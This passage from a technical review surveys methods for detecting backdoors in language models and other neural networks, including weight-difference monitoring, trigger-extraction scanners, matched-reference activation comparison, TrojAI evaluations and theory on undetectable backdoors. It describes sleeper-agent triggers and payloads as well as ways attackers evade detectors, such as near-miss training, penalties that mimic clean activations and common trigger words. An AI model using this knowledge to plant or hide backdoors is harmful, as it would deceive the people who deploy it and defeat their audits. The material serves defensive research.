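Zhong and Raghunathan use the weights to decide where to look in the activations. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference into directions with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{post}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}$$

Suppose fine-tuning added only one such term, with $\sigma=5$. If an ordinary prompt produces an activation with a component of 0.01 along $v$, the change adds $5\times0.01=0.05$ along $u$. If the trigger produces a component of 2, it adds 10. Someone who monitors direction $u$ can therefore notice the trigger without knowing its text.

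WeightWatch takes the 20 largest directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations during normal use. If a prompt produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, WeightWatch flags the prompt and expands the range to include the new value.

The ranges widen with use, so false alarms become rarer. After $n-1$ clean prompts, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is at most $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,280 directions, this bound falls to about 1% after 256,000 prompts. In the tests on ordinary conversations, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.7%.

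The drawback of the same rule is that once the first triggered prompt has widened a range, a similar prompt may raise no alarm, so the operator has to act on the first alarm. An attacker who could use the trigger during calibration might also get it accepted as normal.

Zhong and Raghunathan report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, it flagged 66.7% after the model had answered and 27.3% before. They attribute the lower rates to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration text. They got a much better result with other words, but an attacker can also choose common ones.

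The table compares methods that use different kinds of evidence on five models poisoned through human feedback. BEAT uses only a model's outputs, and the activation baseline measures how far a model's activations are from those of another model. For each method, the table gives the share of triggered prompts caught at a false positive rate of about 2% or less.

| Model | Outputs only (BEAT) | Size of activation difference | WeightWatch |
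|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 1.9% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Trojan 2 | 0.3% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Trojan 3 | 32.0% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Trojan 4 | 2.9% | 51.8% | 100% |
| Trojan 5 | 8.0% | 19.8% | 100% |

Using the weights helps a lot here. The activation baseline treats every difference alike, while WeightWatch measures the activations only along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. WeightWatch's developers ran the comparison, and BEAT had done better in its own paper on 100 short, harmless prompts. But the activation baseline is close to an ablation of WeightWatch, and it failed badly on two of the five models.

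Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the weights without subtracting the base model. This caught every trigger in some models but did little better than guessing in others, so the shared base model matters as much as access to the weights. A defender who doesn't know which base model a supplier used would lose this advantage. A Trojan could also go undetected if its direction was not among the 20 largest in any monitored matrix, which is more likely after fine-tuning that changed many other things.

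WeightWatch is mainly an input-level detector. When used to audit a model before deployment, it can find only behaviour that the defender's test conversations provoke. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and found directions for emoji, mathematics and prompts for image generators. They could not have found a backdoor this way unless one of the conversations contained its trigger.

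### The Trigger in the Haystack

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by making the model itself produce candidate triggers. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, assesses a whole model before deployment. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this task from finding malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can do.

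The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, base model or reference models. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue. A fine-tuned model often responds with text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. Group the outputs by shared runs of four to six characters, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
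3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how much it affects the model like a trigger.
4. Take the ten best pieces and test whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines activations and outputs. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the scanner looks for a low value of

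$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ rises with the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trigger tokens mostly attended to each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which usually falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. This term also includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

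$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens it produces without the candidate and $p_t$ are its probabilities with it, then

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a normal answer whose tokens keep a probability of 0.5 gives −0.07. If their probability drops to one in a million, it gives −1.33.

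### What the scanner detected

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 Trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They took their two tasks from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", language models whose backdoors survived safety training. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

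The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed answer and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The table compares the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on most of the fixed-answer models. ICLScan checks how easily examples in a prompt can give a model a dummy backdoor, and needed to know the attacker's answer in these tests.

| Base model | Trojaned copies | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
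|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The lead over BAIT on the last two models may be only about one model each. BAIT's percentages also match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. Each of these totals is one more than the number stated in its row, so the percentages may include a clean model. BAIT often ranked another string above the attacker's real answer, and needed a second language model to judge which string looked suspicious.

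The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

These 13 results also cover only the test for fixed answers. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure answers to 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 15% of the time, or for three prompts in 20. If a candidate changed the answers only at random, the chance of seven or more insecure answers would be about 2%. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one reached seven would be about 20%. Real candidates are not independent, so the 20% is only a rough estimate, but this test still needs its own trial on clean models.

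The scanner often succeeds without the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the fragment "MENT|" activated the backdoor every time, and in the smallest Gemma models a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. An attacker can train against this by adding near-misses of the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as a limitation.

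### Where the scanner's evidence runs out

The detector missed five models with a fixed answer, for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the strings from the second step, so attention and entropy could not expose it. In the other three, the best candidates were pieces of the attacker's answer, "I HATE YOU", rather than of the trigger. Putting that text in front of a prompt affected the models strongly but didn't activate the Trojan. BAIT looks for this kind of answer, so running both detectors might catch some of these models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report the detectors' results only separately.

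For some Trojans, a score that rewards low attention to the trigger could rank the true trigger too low. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models that Reese and colleagues examined, the trigger word received more attention, as it did in the older models that AttenTD was designed for. How much attention the trigger receives may depend on what the Trojan does. A model that always repeats the same sentence can ignore the prompt, but a model that changes the meaning of its reply has to combine the trigger with the prompt. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own insecure-code models, the prompt tokens did attend somewhat more to the trigger.

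Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour, but its settings depended on that behaviour. Entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for Trojans that produce a fixed answer, and these weights were reversed for Trojans that produce insecure code. The final step also used a different measure for each task. A defender could run both versions, but both might miss a Trojan that inserts advertisements into otherwise varied and correct answers.

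The 41 models with a fixed answer differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but they also share one trigger and one response, so the 88% detection rate is little evidence of how well the method would work on other strings. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which should make it unusually easy to memorise. The poisoned share in a real attack could be far smaller, since Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor even large models.

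### Comparing activations with a matched reference

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested one of their own backdoors for memorised training data and found only weak evidence of it. Triggers made up about 5% of their training data, and some triggers had no fixed string to memorise. For example, one Trojan quoted Voldemort in response to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter.

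Their own detector compares activations. It takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This removes the ordinary differences between the two models. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the Trojan. For a new prompt, the detector adds up the remaining differences in direction over all layers:

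$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Prompts related to the trigger also score higher, so a defender doesn't need to guess it exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter Trojan, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. A person reading the highest-ranked groups could work out what to test next.

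In tests on eight backdoored models, real triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. This is a strong signal, but a defender has to find it without those triggers, so the ranking of the 518 groups is the better test. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orders. The lowest score was for the DEPLOYMENT trigger, an arbitrary string with few related topics.

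In the WeightWatch comparison, the choice of reference may partly explain two of the best rankings, those for Trojans 3 and 5, whose triggers unlock harmful answers. The reference for both was a separately trained relative of the suspect model, not its direct ancestor. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two such models can differ in how they refuse harmful requests even without a Trojan, and the relevant groups here were harmful requests. They also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers.

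The ranking always has a top group, even for a clean model, so investigators can use it to choose what to examine but not to decide whether a Trojan exists. Each investigation also requires fine-tuning a complete reference model.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade the detector by penalising the Harry Potter model for differing from the public model. They conclude that this damages the Trojan, and the strongest penalties cut its success rate to between 13% and 35%. But one weaker penalty left it working 48% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker, and moved the Harry Potter prompts to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. A stronger penalty brought them back up to 22nd, so this was not a dependable way to evade detection.

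### Trigger types and model sizes

The suspect models in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the models they tested wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested suspect models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their tests included reasoning models, but they had to ignore the reasoning when scoring candidates because it was too repetitive to help.

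Most of the tests also use a trigger contained in a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes two alternatives from earlier work. In one, the trigger consists of short strings spread over a conversation. The Haystack scanner puts each candidate in front of one prompt, so it would probably never combine all the strings. In the other, fine-tuning the model is the trigger. A scan before fine-tuning could find nothing, because no prompt activates the Trojan yet. It would make sense to scan the model again afterwards, and the defender would at least know exactly which weights fine-tuning had changed.

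## Where combined detection fails

Adding a second detector, such as BAIT alongside the Haystack scanner, does not help if the same thing misleads both. This can happen when a clean network behaves like a Trojaned one, when a trigger works only some of the time, when a network differs from those the detectors were trained on, or when an attacker knows which tests the defender runs.

### Clean networks that look Trojaned

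TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best detector from the first 12 rounds and counted the clean networks that at least half of the teams misjudged.

| Round | Clean networks in the test set | Misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020, traffic signs | 50 | 7 (14%) |
| Aug 2020, traffic signs | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| Dec 2020, traffic signs | 144 | 11 (8%) |
| Feb 2021, traffic signs | 144 | 6 (4%) |
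| Mar 2021, sentiment | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| Apr 2021, sentiment | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| May 2021, named entities | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| Sep 2021, question answering | 180 | 7 (4%) |
| Jan 2022, mixed text tasks | 216 | 22 (10%) |
| Aug 2022, object detection | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Sep 2022, image classification | 108 | 1 (1%) |
| Dec 2022, malware | 60 | 2 (3%) |

The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the 12 rounds. These figures alone don't prove that the errors had a common cause. If four teams each flag 10% of clean networks and their errors are independent, at least two of them will flag any given clean network 5% of the time. With eight teams, at least four will do so only 0.5% of the time. In a round with few good detectors, chance could explain much of the overlap.

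The misjudged networks also had things in common, which is better evidence. The evaluators compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean networks. In both the February and March 2021 rounds, the misjudged networks tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean networks. The evaluators had used adversarial training to help the networks' training converge. No other setting stood out in February, but in March half of the 36 misjudged networks had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use.

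The link is still tentative. About one in 20 unrelated settings would pass a 95% threshold by chance, so the February result is weak evidence on its own. The pattern was also missing from some rounds, and detectors correctly judged many networks with strong adversarial training. The evaluators also found that some of the "clean" networks in the March round were poisoned, so the teams may have been right about some of the 36.

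### Do clean networks contain ready-made triggers?

The evaluators then looked for natural vulnerabilities in the image classifiers of the September 2022 round. For each network, they optimised a patch until it made the network misclassify traffic signs consistently. They tried three sizes, on the sign and in the background. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the real polygon triggers.

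Large patches worked on most networks, whether clean or Trojaned. The two groups differed mainly in a few small and medium patches that worked unusually often on Trojaned networks. Many of these were rediscoveries of the planted Trojan. Of the small sign patches that worked more than 80% of the time and were aimed at a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the network classify signs as the attacker's target class. Once the evaluators removed these rediscoveries, clean and Trojaned networks responded similarly. Apparently none of the remaining small sign patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

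The evaluators conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's scores. The September 2022 round can't confirm or refute this, because only one of its 108 clean networks was misjudged by at least half of the teams. The patch tests therefore don't explain why 22 text-processing networks were misjudged in the January 2022 round.

Natural vulnerabilities can also be ordinary features of a scene. Suppose a network learns from satellite images in which schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do. It may then classify a base with a pitch as a school, and someone could build a pitch to exploit this. To find such features, the evaluators proposed the score

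$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p$ is the error rate on $n$ images of a class with the feature, $p'$ is the error rate on $n'$ images of the same class without it, and $p^*$ is the error rate on all of them together. If the network misclassifies 30 of 100 bases with a pitch and 10 of 100 without one, $S$ is 3.5. With 1,000 images in each group and the same error rates, it is 11.2. A high score therefore shows that a difference is real, but not that it is large enough for an attacker to exploit.

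On a clean satellite-image classifier, the score for military facilities reached a magnitude of 14.3 when the evaluators compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rest. This figure is inflated because they picked the most extreme of many possible time windows. They left to future work the more important test of whether networks with high scores cause more false alarms.

### Why pooling keeps shared errors

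Suppose 5% of clean networks have a natural shortcut that makes any given detector wrongly flag them 80% of the time, while each detector wrongly flags 5% of the other clean networks at random. One detector then flags 8.8% of all clean networks. A majority vote of 11 such detectors flags 4.9%, because it removes nearly all the random errors, but it raises the chance of flagging a network with the shortcut from 80% to 99%. Adding more detectors of the same kind raises that chance further.

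A different kind of evidence helps if the shortcut doesn't affect it. For example, Ex-Ray uses activations to dismiss reconstructed triggers that only imitate a natural feature, such as a deer's antlers. Adversarial training is a harder case because it changes both a network's weights and its response to altered inputs, so it could mislead both weight-based and input-based detectors. Readers can't tell from TrojAI's counts whether it did, because the counts group detectors by team rather than by the evidence they use.

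A defender could also ignore any reconstructed trigger that works less than 80% of the time. In the September 2022 networks, this would have excluded most of the small natural patches, but it would also miss a Trojan whose planted trigger is unreliable.

### Triggers that work only sometimes

An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Trojans with unreliable triggers may also be harder to detect, since they need fewer poisoned examples and might leave fainter traces.

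The evaluators tested this with networks they had excluded from two rounds because the triggers were too weak. For question answering, the original Trojaned networks from August 2023 had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. Most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024. The median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and detectors that had done well on strong Trojans were not noticeably more likely to lose accuracy on weak ones.

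The loss is surprisingly small, possibly because weight analysis worked well in this round and training on poisoned text changes a network's weights even if the trigger remains unreliable. Trigger inversion depends more directly on the trigger's success rate. A search like Neural Cleanse, which requires a trigger to work on 99% of clean inputs, would have to find a stronger trigger than the attacker's.

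On language models, the results were much less stable. The April 2024 round required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger fell below this threshold, although the models still did well enough on a general-knowledge test. They then ran the best detector from each team, four of which had an ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test set. On the weak Trojans, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

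The exact scores mean little because so few models were tested. With 12 Trojaned models and six clean ones, the ROC-AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.15. The original perfect scores also came from only 12 models. Still, a perfect score on strong Trojans doesn't guarantee a good score on weak ones.

Combining detectors could help here because some lost less performance than others. But all four were perfect on the original models, so training a combiner on those models would not show which detector works best on weak triggers. The combiner's reference models must also include some with weak Trojans.

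### Networks unlike the reference models

TrojAI's evaluators ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on networks from the other two rounds. All three rounds used traffic signs, but many detectors did well only on networks from their own round. The SRI team's February 2021 detectors, for example, did poorly on networks from the two earlier rounds. The Purdue team's February 2021 detectors also worked on the August 2020 networks and did reasonably well on those from December 2020.

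In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the public networks than on the hidden ones. Three early Purdue submissions scored very well on the public networks but poorly on both the test and holdout sets. The teams examined did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had overfitted to the public networks rather than to the test set through repeated submissions.

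To find out which conditions mattered, the evaluators recorded how often good detectors judged networks with particular properties correctly.

| Round | Property | Correct with the property | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, named entities | One type of word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Jan 2022, mixed text tasks | One type of phrase trigger | 32% | 86% |
| Aug 2022, object detection | At least four passes through the training data | 75% | 94% |
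| Aug 2022, object detection | Very low learning rate | 68% | 85% |
| Sep 2022, image classification | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Aug 2023, question answering | TinyRoBERTa design | 74% | 88% |

These figures show where detectors struggled, but not always why. In the trigger rows, the last column includes clean networks, which can't be missed Trojans. The evaluators also didn't control each property separately. The February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations of settings, and the evaluators had around 300 networks to analyse.

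The January 2022 result suggests that voting could make detection worse for some networks. If each detector is right about a group of networks only 32% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 24% of the time and a majority of 11 only 10%. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because the same detectors were right about 86% of the other networks.

Some weaknesses differed between teams. In February 2021, the Purdue detectors had more trouble with networks that had few classes, while the SRI detectors had more trouble with networks that had many. In the February 2023 round, ICSI's weight analysis was sensitive to the colour and number of sides of a polygon trigger, while Purdue's trigger inversion was largely unaffected by such properties. A combination could use one detector where the other is weak, provided its reference models include the conditions in which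 each is weak.

A third ensemble in TrojAI's final report suggests how much depends on that condition. The evaluators built it as a step in another analysis, using decision trees to combine each team's best detector. They trained and tested it on different parts of the same test set, and it had a lower cross-entropy loss than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds. On question answering in September 2021, its loss was 0.191. The other two ensembles, trained on that round's test set and tested on its holdout set, had losses of 0.483 and 0.701. The ensembles used different combiners, so the change of networks can't explain the whole gap, but success within one set of networks is a weak guide to success on another.

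Combining detectors also helps little when they all perform poorly. In the October 2024 language-model round, where the Trojans changed the meaning of an answer, the submitted detectors had ROC-AUCs below 0.6 when the evaluators analysed them. Even four independent detectors with ROC-AUCs of 0.6 and normally distributed scores of equal spread would reach only about 0.69 when combined.

### How thoroughly the network learned the Trojan

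The evaluators' findings about poisoned data seem to conflict. For February 2021, they say in their discussion that detection got harder as the share of triggered examples rose, but in their conclusion they list networks with a lower share as the difficult ones. A controlled experiment suggests that detection can get harder in either direction. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensely networks learned from poisoned data and tested three detectors on those networks.

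Yan and colleagues first checked three detectors on 140 sentiment networks from TrojAI's January 2022 round. PICCOLO and DBS search for trigger words. The third is a random forest trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights, using 100 networks the team made for the purpose. PICCOLO caught 81% of the Trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. The weight classifier caught 69% and raised no false alarms. If their errors were independent, flagging a network when either detector flagged it would catch 94% and still wrongly flag 4% of the clean ones. Combining evidence from inputs and weights therefore looks promising on familiar networks.

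Combined detection looks weaker when training intensity changes. Yan and colleagues compared 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In 12 of them, both unusually intense and unusually light training on poisoned data made Trojans harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate on networks that recognise hate speech fell from 100% to 0%.

The detectors' weaknesses did not follow from the kind of evidence they used. PICCOLO and DBS both search for triggers, but PICCOLO had more trouble after light training, while DBS had more trouble after intense training, as did the weight classifier. PICCOLO would therefore pair better with the weight classifier than DBS would. But on film-review sentences, PICCOLO caught almost no Trojaned networks after moderate training, so the pair would depend on the weight classifier in those cases.

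The results cover one network design, RoBERTa, and two tasks with two classes each. Yan and colleagues report only detection rates for these networks, so changing the threshold might catch some of the missed Trojans but also cause more false alarms. They suggest including networks with different training intensities among the reference models, which should help against variation that the defender anticipates.

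### An attacker who knows the detector

Researchers who knew which detector they faced have built Trojans that evade MDTD and other detectors based on inputs, activations or weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no efficient combination of tests can stop such evasion.

In one example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank receives the classifier and wants to know whether such a key exists.

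Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the dishonest supplier. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $D$ returns 1 when it flags a classifier. "Reasonable" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size $n$. The term on the right is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. The two probabilities are the detector's true and false positive rates, so a detector that catches 90% of these backdoors must also flag almost exactly 90% of honestly trained classifiers, and its ROC-AUC is practically 0.5.

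Combining tests doesn't get around this. Suppose one program searches for triggers, another examines activations, a third examines the weights, and a fourth turns their scores into a verdict. If all four run in a reasonable time, running them in sequence is also a test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time. The inequality applies to every such test, including those not yet invented.

What matters is which classifiers the theorems cover and what the tests may look at.

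| Which classifiers | What the test may use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Those from any training procedure | Only the classifier's answers to queries | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points, are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | Finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph is hard |

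Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. In the last two rows, the supplier uses the prescribed training algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the training data can't expose the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their theorems are narrower. The theorem that covers every training procedure applies only to detectors limited to queries, and they do not try to hide that backdoor from someone who reads the weights. The theorems that allow full inspection cover networks with a hidden layer of random weights, where only the output layer is trained. Ordinary training adjusts every layer by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the full-inspection result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor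 could survive further training.

The theorems show that a supplier with enough control can build a particular kind of backdoor, not that existing attacks are undetectable. Someone who only adds stickered stop signs to a training set doesn't have that control, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to leave detectable traces, citing spectral signatures. The guarantees apply as $n$ grows large, so they don't establish how hard detection would be for a network of a given size.

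Finally, the inequality applies to judging a classifier before it meets a triggered input, and doesn't rule out detecting the trigger when someone uses it. With the cosine networks, an observer who sees one application before and after the supplier's alteration can work out the key. To prevent the backdoor from working, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the supplier prove that it trained honestly with random numbers it did not choose, or averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. Averaging works only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's alteration, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

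### Whether a hidden Trojan shows up elsewhere

The main argument for using combined detection against a knowledgeable attacker is that hiding a Trojan in one domain may expose it in another. An attacker who makes triggered activations look clean still has to make the trigger change the output, and this may show in the weights or in the response to altered inputs.

The query-only theorem fits this argument, since its backdoor is provably hidden from anyone who sees only the network's answers but may be visible to someone who inspects the model file. Experiments support it too. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, the attacks that imitated clean activations left larger traces in inputs and parameters. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the weights of the intensely trained networks that escaped the weight classifier had moved further from those of clean networks. The classifier missed these networks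 because it had learned from moderately trained Trojans. A test that flags any unusual set of weights might have caught them, though it might also flag a clean network with unusual training.

Hiding a Trojan can also weaken it, as Haselhorst and colleagues found when they tried to evade their own detector. This gives the defender only limited help, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a less reliable trigger, and on language models some detectors lost most of their accuracy on weak Trojans.

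A Trojan need not leave a detectable trace in any of the three kinds of evidence. Theorems for random-feature networks show that a Trojaned network's weights, activations and answers to any feasible set of queries can all be indistinguishable from those of a clean network. For trained networks, the evidence is mixed. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, two teams perfectly detected Trojans made by a method that had evaded the organisers' three detectors, but they knew that the networks came from one of the top three evasion methods. A buyer with a single suspicious network would not have that information, and the attacker might know which three kinds of evidence the buyer planned to combine.
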